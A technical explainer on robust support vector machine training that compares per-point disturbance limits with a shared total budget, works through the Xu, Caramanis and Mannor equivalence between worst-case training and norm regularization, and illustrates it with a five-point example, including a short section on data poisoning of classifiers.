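# Robust classification with a limit on the total disturbance of the training data, compared with separate limits on each point

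## What it means to train a classifier against a worst case

A classifier is a rule that sorts items into classes, such as emails into spam or legitimate mail, or saliva samples into infected or healthy. In machine learning, a program derives the rule from training data, a list of items with their recorded measurements (the features) and correct class (the label). Ordinary training treats the recorded features as exact, but they are often wrong because instruments drift, people mistype, and spammers disguise their emails to get past filters. In robust training, whoever trains the classifier specifies how far the recorded features may lie from the true ones, and the program looks for the rule that performs best under the most damaging error within that range.

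Early methods set a separate limit on the error in each training point. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, instead limited the total error across all points. They showed that, with this limit, robust training is equivalent to training a support vector machine with an ordinary penalty on the size of its weights, which practitioners had long done without considering worst cases.

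### Linear classifiers and the hinge loss

The training data consist of m points. Point i has features x_i and a label y_i, which is +1 or −1. A linear classifier consists of a weight vector w, with one weight per feature, and an offset b. For an item with features x, it multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results, and adds b to get the score w·x + b. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The boundary between the classes is the set of points where the score is zero, which is a straight line when there are two features and a threshold when there is one.

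The margin score of point i is m_i = y_i(w·x_i + b). It is positive when the point lies on the correct side of the boundary, and it grows as the point moves farther from the boundary on that side. The support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, max(1 − m_i, 0), instead of counting the points with negative margin scores, because that count jumps as w and b vary and is hard to minimize. The hinge loss is zero when the margin score is 1 or more, and below 1 it rises by one for every unit the score falls. A misclassified point therefore has a loss of at least 1, so the total hinge loss is at least the number of training mistakes.

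In a small example, five points lie on a line, three labeled +1 and two labeled −1. The classifier has w = 1 and b = 0, so it predicts the sign of x.

| x | Label | Margin score | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | +1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1.2 | +1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| −1.6 | −1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The total hinge loss is 2.1. The classifier makes one mistake, at −0.5. The point at −0.4 adds a smaller loss because it is on the right side but too close to the threshold. No threshold could classify all five points correctly, because the +1 point at −0.5 sits between the two −1 points. Data of this kind are called non-separable, and the theorem of Xu and colleagues assumes them. The choice w = 1, b = 0 is slightly off the optimum, since the minimum total loss is about 2.07, at w = 5/7 and b = 1/7.

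An SVM regularizes by adding a penalty on the size of w to the training loss. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen, 2026) starts from the usual "soft-margin" form, which minimizes ½‖w‖² plus a constant C times the total hinge loss. Geometrically, the penalty favors a wide strip between the classes, because the region where the score lies between −1 and +1 has width 2/‖w‖. The traditional statistical reason for the penalty is to limit overfitting. A classifier free to use any weights can fit accidents of the training data, and the penalty restricts how elaborate that fit can be.

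Xu and colleagues use a variant that minimizes c‖w‖ plus the total hinge loss. The norm is not squared, and the constant multiplies the penalty instead of the loss. With suitable constants, the two forms give the same classifiers, but increasing c strengthens the penalty, while increasing C weakens it.

### How far a disturbance can move a score

A norm measures the size of a vector. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, another norm adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, and a third takes the largest of those values. For robust training, we need to know how much a disturbance δ of limited size can change a linear score with weights w, which is the largest possible value of w·δ.

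If w = (3, 4) and δ has size at most 1, the largest possible value of w·δ depends on how size is measured. If size is Euclidean length, the maximum is 5, reached when δ = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way as w. If size is the largest absolute coordinate, the maximum is 7, reached when δ = (1, 1). If size is the sum of the absolute coordinates, the maximum is 4, reached when δ = (0, 1), which puts the whole allowance on the feature with the larger weight.

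The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, is the largest value that w·δ can reach when δ has norm at most 1. The example shows the three standard pairs. The dual of the Euclidean norm is itself (the length of w is 5), the dual of the largest-coordinate norm is the sum norm (3 + 4 = 7), and the dual of the sum norm is the largest-coordinate norm (4). A disturbance of size ρ can lower a margin score by as much as ρ‖w‖∗. On a line, all of these norms are the absolute value, so ‖w‖∗ is |w| in the five-point example.

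The choice of norm reflects an assumption about how errors are spread across a point's features. The largest-coordinate norm allows every feature to be off by the full amount at once, while the sum norm limits the total error across features, so an error in one reduces the error allowed in the others.

### The min-max problem

Let δ_i be the disturbance of point i, the unknown difference between its recorded features and the features it should have had. The correct features are then x_i − δ_i. (Some authors add δ_i where Xu and colleagues subtract it. For sets that are symmetric around zero, as all norm limits are, the sign makes no difference.) The uncertainty set N is the collection of all joint disturbances (δ_1, …, δ_m) against which one wants protection. Robust training solves

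min over (w, b) of max over (δ_1, …, δ_m) in N of Σ_i max(1 − y_i(w·(x_i − δ_i) + b), 0).

For a fixed candidate w and b, the inner maximization considers every joint disturbance in N, corrects the data accordingly, and finds the largest total hinge loss, which is the candidate's worst case. The outer minimization then chooses the candidate whose worst case is smallest. The most damaging disturbance can differ between candidates because the maximization is done separately for each one.

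Checking every disturbance in N is usually impossible, because there are infinitely many. For suitable sets, the inner maximum has a formula, and substituting it gives the robust counterpart, an ordinary optimization problem with the same solution. The objective can also include a penalty r(w, b). According to Xu and colleagues, nearly all robust classifiers before theirs included one, which hid the fact that protection against disturbance can by itself have the effect of a penalty.

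Xu and colleagues give several reasons to train a classifier against the worst case. Sometimes the designer knows that small changes should not matter, as when a picture shifts slightly and still shows the same object. Sometimes an opponent chooses the changes, as in their example of spam senders. Training data and later data may also come from different processes, for instance when a real-time system has less time to take each measurement and so takes it less accurately. Finally, methods that require a correct classification with a stated probability often reduce to the same min-max form.

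### Separate limits, shared limits and the word "box"

Two kinds of uncertainty set matter most. With separate limits, each point has its own allowance:

N = {(δ_1, …, δ_m) : ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ρ for every i}.

With a shared limit, one budget covers all the points:

N = {(δ_1, …, δ_m) : ‖δ_1‖ + … + ‖δ_m‖ ≤ c}.

In the five-point example, ρ = 1 allows all five points to be wrong by 1 at the same time, for a total of 5. Setting c = 1 instead limits the total to 1, so if the point at −0.5 is wrong by the full amount, the other four must be exactly right.

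The radius ρ may differ from point to point, and the allowance need not come from a norm. The limits are separate because the set is a product, N_1 × … × N_m, so the error at one point does not restrict the errors at the others. Xu and colleagues call such sets "box-type", but elsewhere a box is the shape of the allowance around one point. *A Robust Support Vector Machine Approach for Raman Data Classification* (Piazza, Spinelli and colleagues, 2025), a study that diagnoses COVID-19 from the light scattered by saliva samples, distinguishes polyhedral, spherical and box sets around each observation. Its box is the cube that the largest-coordinate norm produces. All three shapes are box-type in the sense of Xu and colleagues, since every observation has its own set. A shared limit can measure each disturbance by the largest-coordinate norm and still not be box-type. Here "box" always refers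 to the product over points.

The name of a method can also mislead. Nguyen and colleagues study a "robust SVM" in which every point has a ball of radius ρ_i around it, and they credit the model to Xu and colleagues. But Xu and colleagues attribute this product form to earlier work and criticize it as too cautious. Their own contribution was the set that is not a product. Readers who see "the robust SVM of Xu et al." in a recent paper therefore need to check the constraint to know which model it means.

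### What the solution guarantees

Let V be the optimal value of the min-max problem without an extra penalty, and let ŵ and b̂ be the classifier that attains it. Suppose the true disturbance lies in N. Then

loss of (ŵ, b̂) on the correct data ≤ largest loss of (ŵ, b̂) over N = V.

The maximum, V, is taken over a set of disturbances that includes the true one, so the classifier's loss on the correct training points is at most V. Each mistake adds at least 1 to the loss, so V also bounds the number of mistakes. If V is 3.1, the classifier gets at most three of the correct training points wrong, even though nobody knows what those points are.

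This bound is true but useless when V is large, and it guarantees nothing if the real disturbance falls outside N. It also doesn't guarantee that the robust classifier beats an ordinary one on the correct data. When the errors happen to be harmless, ordinary training may well do better.

Xu and colleagues also apply the inequality to future data, treating the disturbance as the difference between the training data and new data instead of as errors in the record. Suppose five new points arrive, with labels matching the old ones: 2.3, 1.0 and −0.9 with label +1, and −1.5 and −0.2 with label −1. Pairing them with the original five gives shifts of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, a total of 1.1. For w = 1 and b = 0, the hinge loss is 1.9 + 0.8 = 2.7 on the new points, against 2.1 on the old. Three of the five shifts add no loss, because those points still have margin scores of at least 1. A total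 shift of 1.1 could add at most 1.1 to the loss, since each unit of movement lowers a margin score by at most |w| = 1. For a classifier trained with a shared limit of at least 1.1, V bounds the loss on the new points in the same way.

The min-max bound holds for each disturbance in N, however it arose, so it requires no assumption about where the points came from and does not depend on how rich the class of candidate classifiers is. It covers correlated or maliciously chosen disturbances as long as they are in N. By contrast, the usual theory of learning assumes that training and future data are independent draws from one distribution, and its bounds get worse as the class of classifiers gets richer.

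Without independence, one has to assume that the future points, suitably paired with the training points, lie close enough to them, and the training data alone cannot establish that. To get a result about ordinary learning, Xu and colleagues therefore assume that all points are independent draws from one distribution on a bounded region. They divide the region into cells so small that two points in the same cell are at most c apart. As m grows, the numbers of training points and test points of each label in each cell come into balance, so the share of test points left without a partner goes to zero. The average error on test data is then at most that share, plus c‖w‖, plus the average hinge loss in training. Independence is needed only to pair the points, and the rest of the bound follows from the worst-case inequality. The Wasserstein distance is also based on measuring the gap between two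 collections of data by the average distance between paired points.

### An attacker who moves before training

Min-max training does not necessarily solve the problem of tampered training data. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates evasion attacks, in which the adversary modifies the items that a trained classifier has to judge, from data poisoning, in which the adversary inserts or modifies training samples so that training goes wrong. Researchers have devised poisoning attacks specifically against SVMs.

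Evasion follows the min-max order, in which the classifier is chosen first and the disturbance second. Poisoning reverses this order, and the five points show how it can harm a learner without protection. Suppose they are the correct data, and an attacker shifts the +1 point at −0.5 by 0.11, to −0.39, before training. A threshold between −0.40 and −0.39 now separates the altered data perfectly. A program that minimizes the hinge loss alone can reduce it to zero, but this requires a weight of at least 200, because the score must rise from −1 to +1 across a gap of 0.01. With w = 200 and b = 79, the correct point at −0.5 gets a score of −21 and a hinge loss of 22. If the same program had been trained on the correct data, its total hinge loss would have been 2.07.

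A min-max learner with a shared budget of c = 0.11, trained on the tampered record, does not return the solution with w = 200, because the worst-case loss there is 22. It returns w = 5/7 and b = 1/7, where the worst-case loss is lowest, at about 2.07. The loss of this solution on the correct data is also about 2.07, which is the most the guarantee allows.

The guarantee therefore applies only to a learner that solved the min-max problem with a set of disturbances that contains the attack. It does not cover someone who trained in the ordinary way on data that another person had already altered. Even when the guarantee applies, V depends on the tampered data, so an attacker who can alter the data more can raise V until the bound is useless. The set also includes only changes to the features of existing points, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who adds points or changes labels.

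Certifying a training procedure against poisoning requires following each possible change to the data through training to the resulting predictions. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and describes it as less explored than robustness at the time of use. Its method writes the adversary's changes, the training steps and the test objective as one large optimization problem, for a fixed starting point and a fixed order of the data.

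### Robust optimization and robust statistics

The word "robust" has an older, different meaning in statistics. Robust statistics studies how a given method reacts when the data or the distribution behind them change a little. One of its standard tools, the influence function, measures the effect of an infinitesimal amount of contamination on an estimate. Xu and colleagues cite a 2004 result of Christmann and Steinwart that many kernel classifiers, including SVMs, have a finite influence function. Xu and colleagues call robust statistics analytical and robust optimization constructive. The first measures the sensitivity of an existing method, while the second builds a protected version of a method. For example, adding a worst case under a shared limit to plain minimization of the hinge loss produces the SVM.

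*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes distributionally robust optimization from robust statistics by whether the data change after or before the decision. In distributionally robust optimization, the learner is pessimistic and solves a min-max problem to guard against a change that comes after the decision. The robust statistician tries to undo contamination that has already happened, and so solves a min-min problem, choosing the classifier together with the most favourable correction of the data.

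If the position of the +1 point at −0.5 may be wrong by up to 1.5, the two attitudes give very different losses, even with w = 1 and b = 0 unchanged. The optimist assumes that the point belongs at 1, which lowers the total loss from 2.1 to 0.6. The pessimist assumes that it belongs at −2, which raises the total loss to 3.6. The timing of the errors does not alone settle which of them is right, because Xu and colleagues also start from errors already present in the training data and still plan for the worst. Their method accepts a higher loss on the recorded data in return for a bound that holds for any errors in the set, without trying to find out which points are wrong.

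## Giving every training point its own limit

With separate limits, each δ_i can take any value of norm up to ρ, whatever the others are. Each δ_i affects only its own point's loss, so the largest total loss is the sum of each point's largest loss.

If the recorded features of point i are off by δ_i, the loss on the correct features is max(1 − m_i + y_i w·δ_i, 0). By the definition of the dual norm, the most that y_i w·δ_i can reach is ρ‖w‖∗, whichever label the point has, so robust training comes down to

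min over (w, b) of Σ_i max(1 − m_i + ρ‖w‖∗, 0).

This is the robust counterpart for separate limits. It no longer contains disturbances, and it is convex, so any local minimum a solver finds is also a global minimum. If the points have different radii, ρ_i replaces ρ.

An ordinary SVM penalizes the size of w once, outside the sum of hinge losses. Here the penalty ρ‖w‖∗ is inside each hinge term. A point adds no loss only if its margin score is at least 1 + ρ‖w‖∗, and the loss of every point below that threshold includes ρ‖w‖∗. The penalty on large weights therefore grows with the number of points below the threshold.

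For the five points on a line, with w = 1, b = 0 and ρ = 1, the worst case looks like this:

| Recorded x | Label | Hinge loss | Worst-case x | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | +1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1.2 | +1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | +1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| −1.6 | −1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| −0.4 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The total rises from 2.1 to 5.3. It would have risen by 5 if the full shift had counted at every point, but the point at 2.5 has enough margin to offset all of it, and the points at 1.2 and −1.6 have enough to offset part of it.

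Minimizing the worst-case loss with ρ = 1 gives a different classifier, w = 0 and b = 1, with a worst-case loss of 4. It ignores the feature and predicts +1 for every input. For these five points, any radius above 0.675 gives the same classifier.

### Which solver each norm needs

Standard solvers do not accept maxima and norms directly, so the usual reformulation adds a loss variable ξ_i for each point and one variable t for the norm. It then minimizes Σ_i ξ_i subject to ξ_i ≥ 1 − m_i + ρt, ξ_i ≥ 0 and ‖w‖∗ ≤ t. Everything except the last condition is linear in the unknowns, so the choice of norm determines the type of problem.

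| Limit on each disturbance | Condition on w | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute coordinate at most ρ | Sum of absolute weights at most t | Linear program |
| Sum of absolute coordinates at most ρ | Every absolute weight at most t | Linear program |
| Euclidean length at most ρ | Euclidean length of w at most t | Second-order cone program |

A linear program has a linear objective and linear constraints. A second-order cone program also allows constraints that keep the length of a vector below a linear expression. Solvers for both are widely available.

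The allowance can also be an ellipsoid, which suits features with unequal or correlated errors. Couellan and Jan (2017), in *Feature uncertainty bounding schemes for large robust nonlinear SVM classifiers*, give the robust loss for this case. The term ρ‖w‖∗ becomes γ_i times the norm of w after a linear transformation that depends on the ellipsoid's shape. Each point then adds its own cone constraint. The number of operations per iteration in the standard interior-point solvers grows with the cube of the number of cones, so doubling the data makes each iteration take about eight times as many operations.

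For large data sets, Couellan and Jan recommend stochastic gradient methods instead. These repeatedly pick a random training point, compute the slope of its loss, and adjust w and b a little. This works because the robust loss is still a sum with one term per point.

The same derivation works for logistic regression, which replaces the hinge loss with log(1 + exp(−m_i)). This loss also falls as the margin score rises, so the worst disturbance is the same, and the robust counterpart minimizes

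Σ_i log(1 + exp(−m_i + ρ‖w‖∗)).

On the five points, with w = 1, b = 0 and ρ = 1, the logistic loss rises from 2.01 to 3.98. Every point adds to the increase, even the one at 2.5, because the logistic loss never reaches zero. The problem is convex but needs a solver that handles exponentials.

### What the worst case looks like

For a given w, let v be a vector of norm 1 for which w·v = ‖w‖∗. The worst disturbance is δ_i = y_i ρv, so the correct position of each +1 point is x_i − ρv and that of each −1 point is x_i + ρv. All points in a class move by the same vector, and the two classes move in opposite directions. Correctly classified points move toward the boundary and may cross it, while misclassified points move farther from it. In the example, the −1 point at −0.4 crosses to 0.6, which raises the number of mistakes from one to two.

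A fault that affects all measurements alike does less damage, because it raises the loss on one class and lowers it on the other. If an instrument reads every x too high by 1, the loss on the correct values is 3.3, and if it reads too low by 1, the loss is 2.5. If each reading is independently off by 1 in a random direction, the average loss is 2.9. The chance that random errors bring the loss to 5.3 is one in 16, and it halves with every further point whose error matters.

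The errors can reach the worst case reliably only if they depend on the label. This could happen if a laboratory measured all the +1 samples on one machine and all the −1 samples on another, and the machines drifted in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues object that separate limits always allow for such a systematic skew, but whether this makes the limits too conservative depends on where the errors come from.

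### Limits derived from probabilities

Early work on separate limits began by assigning probabilities to the possible values of each point. In *A Second Order Cone programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, Bhattacharyya, Shivaswamy and Smola (2004) replaced each exact data point with a normal distribution. They wanted to train on records with missing entries, which can be estimated but not known. Their method did better than the common practice of filling in an estimate and treating it as exact.

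In *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data* (2006), the same three researchers extended the method to any distribution with a known mean and covariance. They require that, for each point,

Pr(y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i) ≥ 1 − κ,

where x_i is now random and κ is the probability of failure that the trainer will accept. The score w·x_i has a mean and a standard deviation, and the constraint holds if the mean margin score exceeds 1 − ξ_i by enough standard deviations. Call that number γ. A version of Chebyshev's inequality states that a random quantity falls γ or more standard deviations below its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + γ²), whatever its distribution. Setting this equal to κ gives γ = √((1 − κ)/κ).

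For κ = 0.05, γ is about 4.36, but γ = 1.64 is enough if the errors are known to be normal. Either way, the condition is the same as requiring every position in an ellipsoid around the mean to satisfy the margin constraint, and γ sets the ellipsoid's size. If the errors are uncorrelated and have standard deviation 0.1 in every direction, the ellipsoid is a ball with radius 0.44 in general and 0.16 for normal errors.

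Shivaswamy and colleagues print the formula for γ with the fraction under the root upside down relative to their own constraint, and Couellan and Jan repeat the error. For κ = 0.05, the printed formula gives 0.23 instead of 4.36, so the classifier would have almost no protection.

With normal errors and κ above one half, γ is negative. The ellipsoid then makes the point's constraint easier to satisfy, and the problem is no longer convex. Shivaswamy and colleagues identify this as the case that Bi and Zhang studied in 2004, using a method that finds only a local optimum.

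The limits are separate because the probabilistic argument gives each point its own distribution and its own constraint. A complete record needs no allowance, and a record with one missing entry needs an allowance only in that feature. But the guarantee also applies to each constraint separately, so with 1,000 points and κ = 0.05, as many as 50 constraints may fail on average. Xu and colleagues add that this approach controls a high quantile of each point's loss, while a trainer may care more about the same quantile of the total loss.

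Trafalis and Gilbert (2006), in *Robust classification and regression using support vector machines*, assumed bounded disturbances instead of a distribution, which leads directly to the robust counterpart with ρ‖w‖∗. A bound requires less knowledge than a distribution, since a manufacturer's stated tolerance for an instrument is enough to set ρ. This approach also allows norms other than the Euclidean one, including those that lead to linear programs.

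### Counting robustness twice

Most of these methods also keep the SVM's penalty on w. With the penalty c‖w‖∗, the training problem becomes

min over (w, b) of c‖w‖∗ + Σ_i max(1 − m_i + ρ‖w‖∗, 0).

Xu and colleagues showed that, on non-separable data, the penalty alone already protects against a total disturbance of up to c. Adding a separate limit for each point protects the classifier even when every point is off by up to ρ and the points share a further disturbance of total size up to c.

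In the five-point example with ρ = 1 and c = 1, the worst loss for w = 1 and b = 0 is 6.3 instead of 5.3. The extra unit goes to a point that already has a loss, such as the point labelled +1 at −0.5, whose true position may now be −2.5. A trainer who knows that no reading is off by more than 1 has therefore guarded against an error of 2. The squared penalty ½‖w‖² has a similar effect, but the value of c it corresponds to depends on the data.

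To avoid this, one can drop the penalty and minimize the robust hinge loss alone, so that all the protection comes from ρ. Keeping the penalty makes sense when it and ρ cover different things, for instance when ρ covers known instrument error and the penalty covers the difference between the training sample and future items. It can also make sense for computational reasons, as in the screening method described below. If a trainer tunes c and ρ together only for accuracy, one can infer little from either value about the size of the errors in the data.

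### Curved boundaries

Separate limits remain common in recent work. Researchers often have error estimates for individual measurements, and a loss with one term per point is convenient to compute. For example, *A Robust Twin Parametric Margin Support Vector Machine for Multiclass Classification* (De Leone, Maggioni and Spinelli, 2023) puts a norm-bounded set around each observation in a problem with more than two classes.

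Extending the method to curved boundaries is harder. A kernel SVM uses a map φ to place each point in a space with more dimensions, often infinitely many, and finds a linear boundary there. That boundary can be curved in the original features. Training uses only the kernel k(x, x′), which gives the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′), so the computer never calculates φ(x) itself. A ball of radius ρ around x_i becomes an irregular region around φ(x_i), and to write the robust counterpart, we must know how far that region extends.

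The kernel supplies the answer, since the squared distance between φ(x + δ) and φ(x) is k(x + δ, x + δ) + k(x, x) − 2k(x + δ, x). Xu and colleagues used this identity to bound the movement for a general class of kernels. Maggioni and Spinelli (2023), in *A Novel Robust Optimization Model for Nonlinear Support Vector Machine*, worked out the radius for specific ones. For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2α²)), and a Euclidean limit ρ, it is

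√(2 − 2 exp(−ρ²/(2α²))).

With α = 1, an input radius ρ of 0.1 gives a radius of about 0.1 in the new space, and an input radius of 1 gives 0.89. The new radius is the same for every point and never exceeds √2, however large ρ is. With polynomial kernels, equal limits on the measurements can become very unequal limits in the space where training takes place. For the kernel (x·x′)², the radius is 2‖x_i‖ρ + ρ², so with ρ = 0.1 a point at distance 3 from the origin gets 0.61 and a point at distance 0.5 gets 0.11.

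If the limit applies to the largest coordinate of the disturbance instead of its Euclidean length, Maggioni and Spinelli first multiply ρ by the square root of the number of features, because a cube's corners are that many times as far from its center as its faces are. With 100 features, the radius in the formula is ten times the error allowed in each feature.

Maggioni and Spinelli write the weight vector as a combination of the mapped training points with coefficients u_j, and subtract the radius times Σ_j √k(x_j, x_j)|u_j| from each margin score. They present the result as equivalent to the original robust problem, but their proof only establishes a bound. The classifier is protected against everything in the stated set and more, because the ball around φ(x_i) contains positions that no disturbance of the measurements can produce. The sum over j can also be much larger than the norm of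 the weight vector, because the absolute values prevent contributions from cancelling as they can in the vector.

In return, the problem is a linear program or a second-order cone program, depending on the penalty. Double counting is easy to see with a Gaussian kernel and the penalty Σ_j |u_j|, where the same sum appears as the penalty and again inside every hinge term.

An exact kernel method needs a table with an entry for every pair of training points, which is too large to store for big data sets. Couellan and Jan replace φ with an explicit approximation. One version draws random vectors ω and represents x by the pairs cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x). Each pair is a point on a circle, and a disturbance δ rotates it by the angle ω·δ, so a limit on δ limits how far the point can move. The final classifier uses the same approximate features, so the bound applies to it. Stochastic gradient methods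 can then train the classifier as in the linear case.

### Discarding points during training

In an ordinary SVM, points well beyond the margin have no effect on the solution. Deleting them before training would save time, but which points these are is not known until training has finished. Nguyen and colleagues found a way to identify many such points early when each point's disturbance has its own Euclidean limit, so that they can be deleted without changing the solution.

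Let w* be the optimal weights. A point whose score m_i satisfies m_i − ρ_i‖w*‖ > 1 has zero loss even in its worst case, so removing it leaves w* unchanged. The dual of the training problem is a maximization problem with one multiplier per point, and its value never exceeds that of the training problem. If m_i − ρ_i‖w*‖ < 1, the point has a positive worst-case loss and its multiplier takes the maximum value C, so the solver can fix the multiplier at C.

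To apply these rules without knowing w*, Nguyen and colleagues calculate the difference G between the training objective at the current weights w and the value of the current dual solution. Because the objective contains the penalty ½‖w‖², w* must lie within a distance R = √(2G) of w. The method then calculates the lowest and highest worst-case scores each point could have for any weights within that distance. If the lowest is above 1, the method discards the point, and if the highest is below 1, it fixes the point's multiplier at C.

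Suppose a point has a current margin score of 1.8, features of length 2 and ρ_i = 0.1, and the current weights have length 1. When G = 0.02, R is 0.2 and the lowest possible worst-case score is 1.8 − 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.28, so the method can remove the point. Earlier in training, when G = 0.5 and R = 1, the same calculation gives −0.4, so the method must keep the point. The method therefore repeats the test as G shrinks.

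Nguyen and colleagues measured training times for 16 combinations of C and ρ on two data sets, averaging 100 runs for each combination. On 569 breast cancer cases, screening made training between 1.07 and 18.96 times as fast. On 4,601 emails from a spam data set, the speed-up was between 1.54 and 9.85 times. The rules settled between 96.5% and 98.9% of the cancer cases and between 89.3% and 99.8% of the emails. (The results section of the paper calls these "features", but the rules act on training points.)

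The comparison used a general-purpose solver because no dedicated software for robust SVMs was available in Python. The gain might be smaller with a solver written for the problem, and both data sets are small by current standards. The method also depends on the penalty ½‖w‖², because without it the gap G does not bound the distance from w to w*. Anyone who drops the penalty to avoid double counting therefore cannot use these rules.

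## Limiting the total disturbance across all points

With a shared limit, the sizes of all the disturbances add up to at most c. An error at one point leaves less for the others, so the largest total loss is no longer the sum of each point's largest loss. Xu and colleagues found that it still has a simple formula. If no linear classifier gets all the training points right, the largest total hinge loss for a given w and b is the ordinary hinge loss plus c‖w‖∗, and robust training comes down to

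min over (w, b) of c‖w‖∗ + Σ_i max(1 − m_i, 0).

The penalty now appears once, outside the sum. When size is measured by Euclidean length, the problem is the norm-regularized SVM.

### How the worst case spends the budget

Suppose an adversary knows w and b and gives point i a share c_i of the budget. The most damaging use of that share lowers the point's margin score by c_i‖w‖∗, so its loss becomes max(1 − m_i + c_i‖w‖∗, 0). As c_i grows, this loss may stay at zero at first, then rises at the constant rate ‖w‖∗. Its slope never falls, so the loss is convex in c_i, and the total loss is convex in the division of the budget. The total loss therefore reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible divisions, and the corner with the largest loss gives the whole budget to a single point.

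The best target is any point whose margin score is at most 1, because its loss rises from the first bit of the budget. A point with a higher score first absorbs some of the budget without any loss. For the five points with w = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the adversary's choices are:

| Point that gets the whole budget | Label | Added loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | +1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 1.2 | +1 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
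| −0.5 | +1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| −1.6 | −1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| −0.4 | −1 | 1 | 3.1 |

The worst loss is 3.1, compared with 5.3 when every point may be off by 1. The adversary could also reach 3.1 by splitting the budget between −0.5 and −0.4, since both losses rise at the same rate. Splitting it equally between −0.5 and 2.5 gives only 2.6, because the half used on 2.5 has no effect.

### Sets that lead to the same penalty

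The result does not depend on the exact form of the limit. Xu and colleagues prove it for a whole family of uncertainty sets, which they build from an "atomic uncertainty set" N_0. This set contains the disturbances that one point could have if it received the entire budget. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- N_0 contains the zero disturbance.
- For every w, the largest value of w·δ over N_0 is finite and equals the largest value of −w·δ.

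The second condition requires, roughly, that the set be bounded and symmetric. All norm balls and ellipsoids centered on zero satisfy it, but a polytope may not. Symmetry matters because the most damaging direction for a +1 point is the opposite of the most damaging direction for a −1 point. Suppose a scale can only read too high, by up to 1, so the correct values lie at or below the recorded ones. If the classifier gives this measurement a positive weight, the error can hurt the +1 points but never the −1 points. If the only misclassified point had the label −1, the adversary could gain nothing by disturbing it.

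A "sublinear aggregated uncertainty set" is any set N of joint disturbances that lies between an inner set N⁻ and an outer set N⁺:

N⁻ = {(δ_1, …, δ_m) : one δ_t is in N_0 and all the others are zero},

N⁺ = {(α_1δ_1, …, α_mδ_m) : every δ_i is in N_0, every α_i ≥ 0, and α_1 + … + α_m = 1}.

The inner set allows only one point to be disturbed at a time, by up to the full limit, while the outer set lets the points share that limit in any proportions. Suppose there are two points on a line and N_0 is the interval from −c to c. With δ_1 on the horizontal axis and δ_2 on the vertical, the inner set is a cross made of two line segments, and the outer set is the diamond with the same four tips. N can be any shape that contains the cross and stays inside the diamond. Separate limits with ρ = c would give the square around the diamond, which is too large to qualify.

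Xu and colleagues give three examples, all with the norm ball of radius c as N_0:

1. The sum of all the ‖δ_i‖ is at most c. This is the outer set itself.
2. One point has a disturbance of size at most c, and the others have none. This is the inner set.
3. The sum of all the √(c‖δ_i‖) is at most c.

The third set allows less total error when the error is spread over more points. With c = 1, a single point may be off by 1, but if all five points are off equally, each may be off by only 0.04, for a total of 0.2. The three sets still lead to the same training problem, so a trainer who fears one badly wrong record and a trainer who fears many small errors with the same total should train the same classifier. The number c can be read as either the most that one point can be off or the most that all of them can be off together.

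### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues covers every set in this family and allows an additional penalty r(w, b) of any kind. If the training data are non-separable, the min-max problem over N is equivalent to

min over (w, b) of r(w, b) + S(w) + Σ_i max(1 − m_i, 0),

where S(w) is the largest value that w·δ can reach for δ in N_0. (If no disturbance attains this value, S(w) is the least upper bound.)

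In the proof, w and b are fixed, and v denotes S(w) plus the ordinary hinge loss. Because N lies between N⁻ and N⁺, its worst-case loss lies between theirs, so it is enough to show that the worst case over N⁻ is at least v and the worst case over N⁺ is at most v.

For the inner set, w and b misclassify some point t because the data are not separable. Its loss is already positive, so any disturbance that lowers its margin score raises its loss by the same amount. The adversary gives this point the whole budget, which adds S(w) to the total loss and brings it to v.

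For the outer set, suppose point i receives the share α_i. Its worst loss is max(1 − m_i + α_iS(w), 0), which is at most max(1 − m_i, 0) + α_iS(w), because disturbing a point with a high score may raise its loss by less than α_iS(w). The shares sum to 1, so adding these inequalities over all points shows that the total loss is at most v.

The worst case over N is therefore exactly v. This holds for every w and b, not only the best ones, so the worst case of any linear classifier, however it was trained, is its hinge loss plus c‖w‖∗. It is also why r can be arbitrary, since adding the same r(w, b) to both sides keeps them equal.

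The step for the outer set works for any data, so v is always an upper bound on the worst case. Only the step for the inner set uses non-separability, and a weaker condition is enough. The published proof uses a point with a negative margin score, but the step works with any point whose score is at most 1.

The theorem also states that a minimum exists if r is lower semi-continuous, a weak form of continuity, but this condition is not enough by itself. For example, with r(w, b) = −10|b|, the objective on the five points falls without limit as b grows. This problem doesn't arise in practice with the usual penalties, which are never negative.

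### The ordinary SVM as a robust classifier

Corollary 4 takes N_0 to be the norm ball of radius c and sets r to zero. S(w) is then c‖w‖∗, and the result is the training problem at the start of this section. (The theorem numbers here are those of the 2008 version. In the 2009 journal version by Xu and colleagues, the general result is Proposition 4 and the special case is Theorem 3.)

On the five points, c = 1 gives w = 5/7 and b = 1/7, with a worst-case loss of about 2.79, compared with 3.1 for w = 1 and b = 0. Training without protection also gives w = 5/7 and b = 1/7. With so few points, the solution changes in jumps as c grows, and this classifier remains the best for every c below 2.7. Above 2.7, the best choice is w = 0 and b = 1, as it was with separate limits and ρ = 1.

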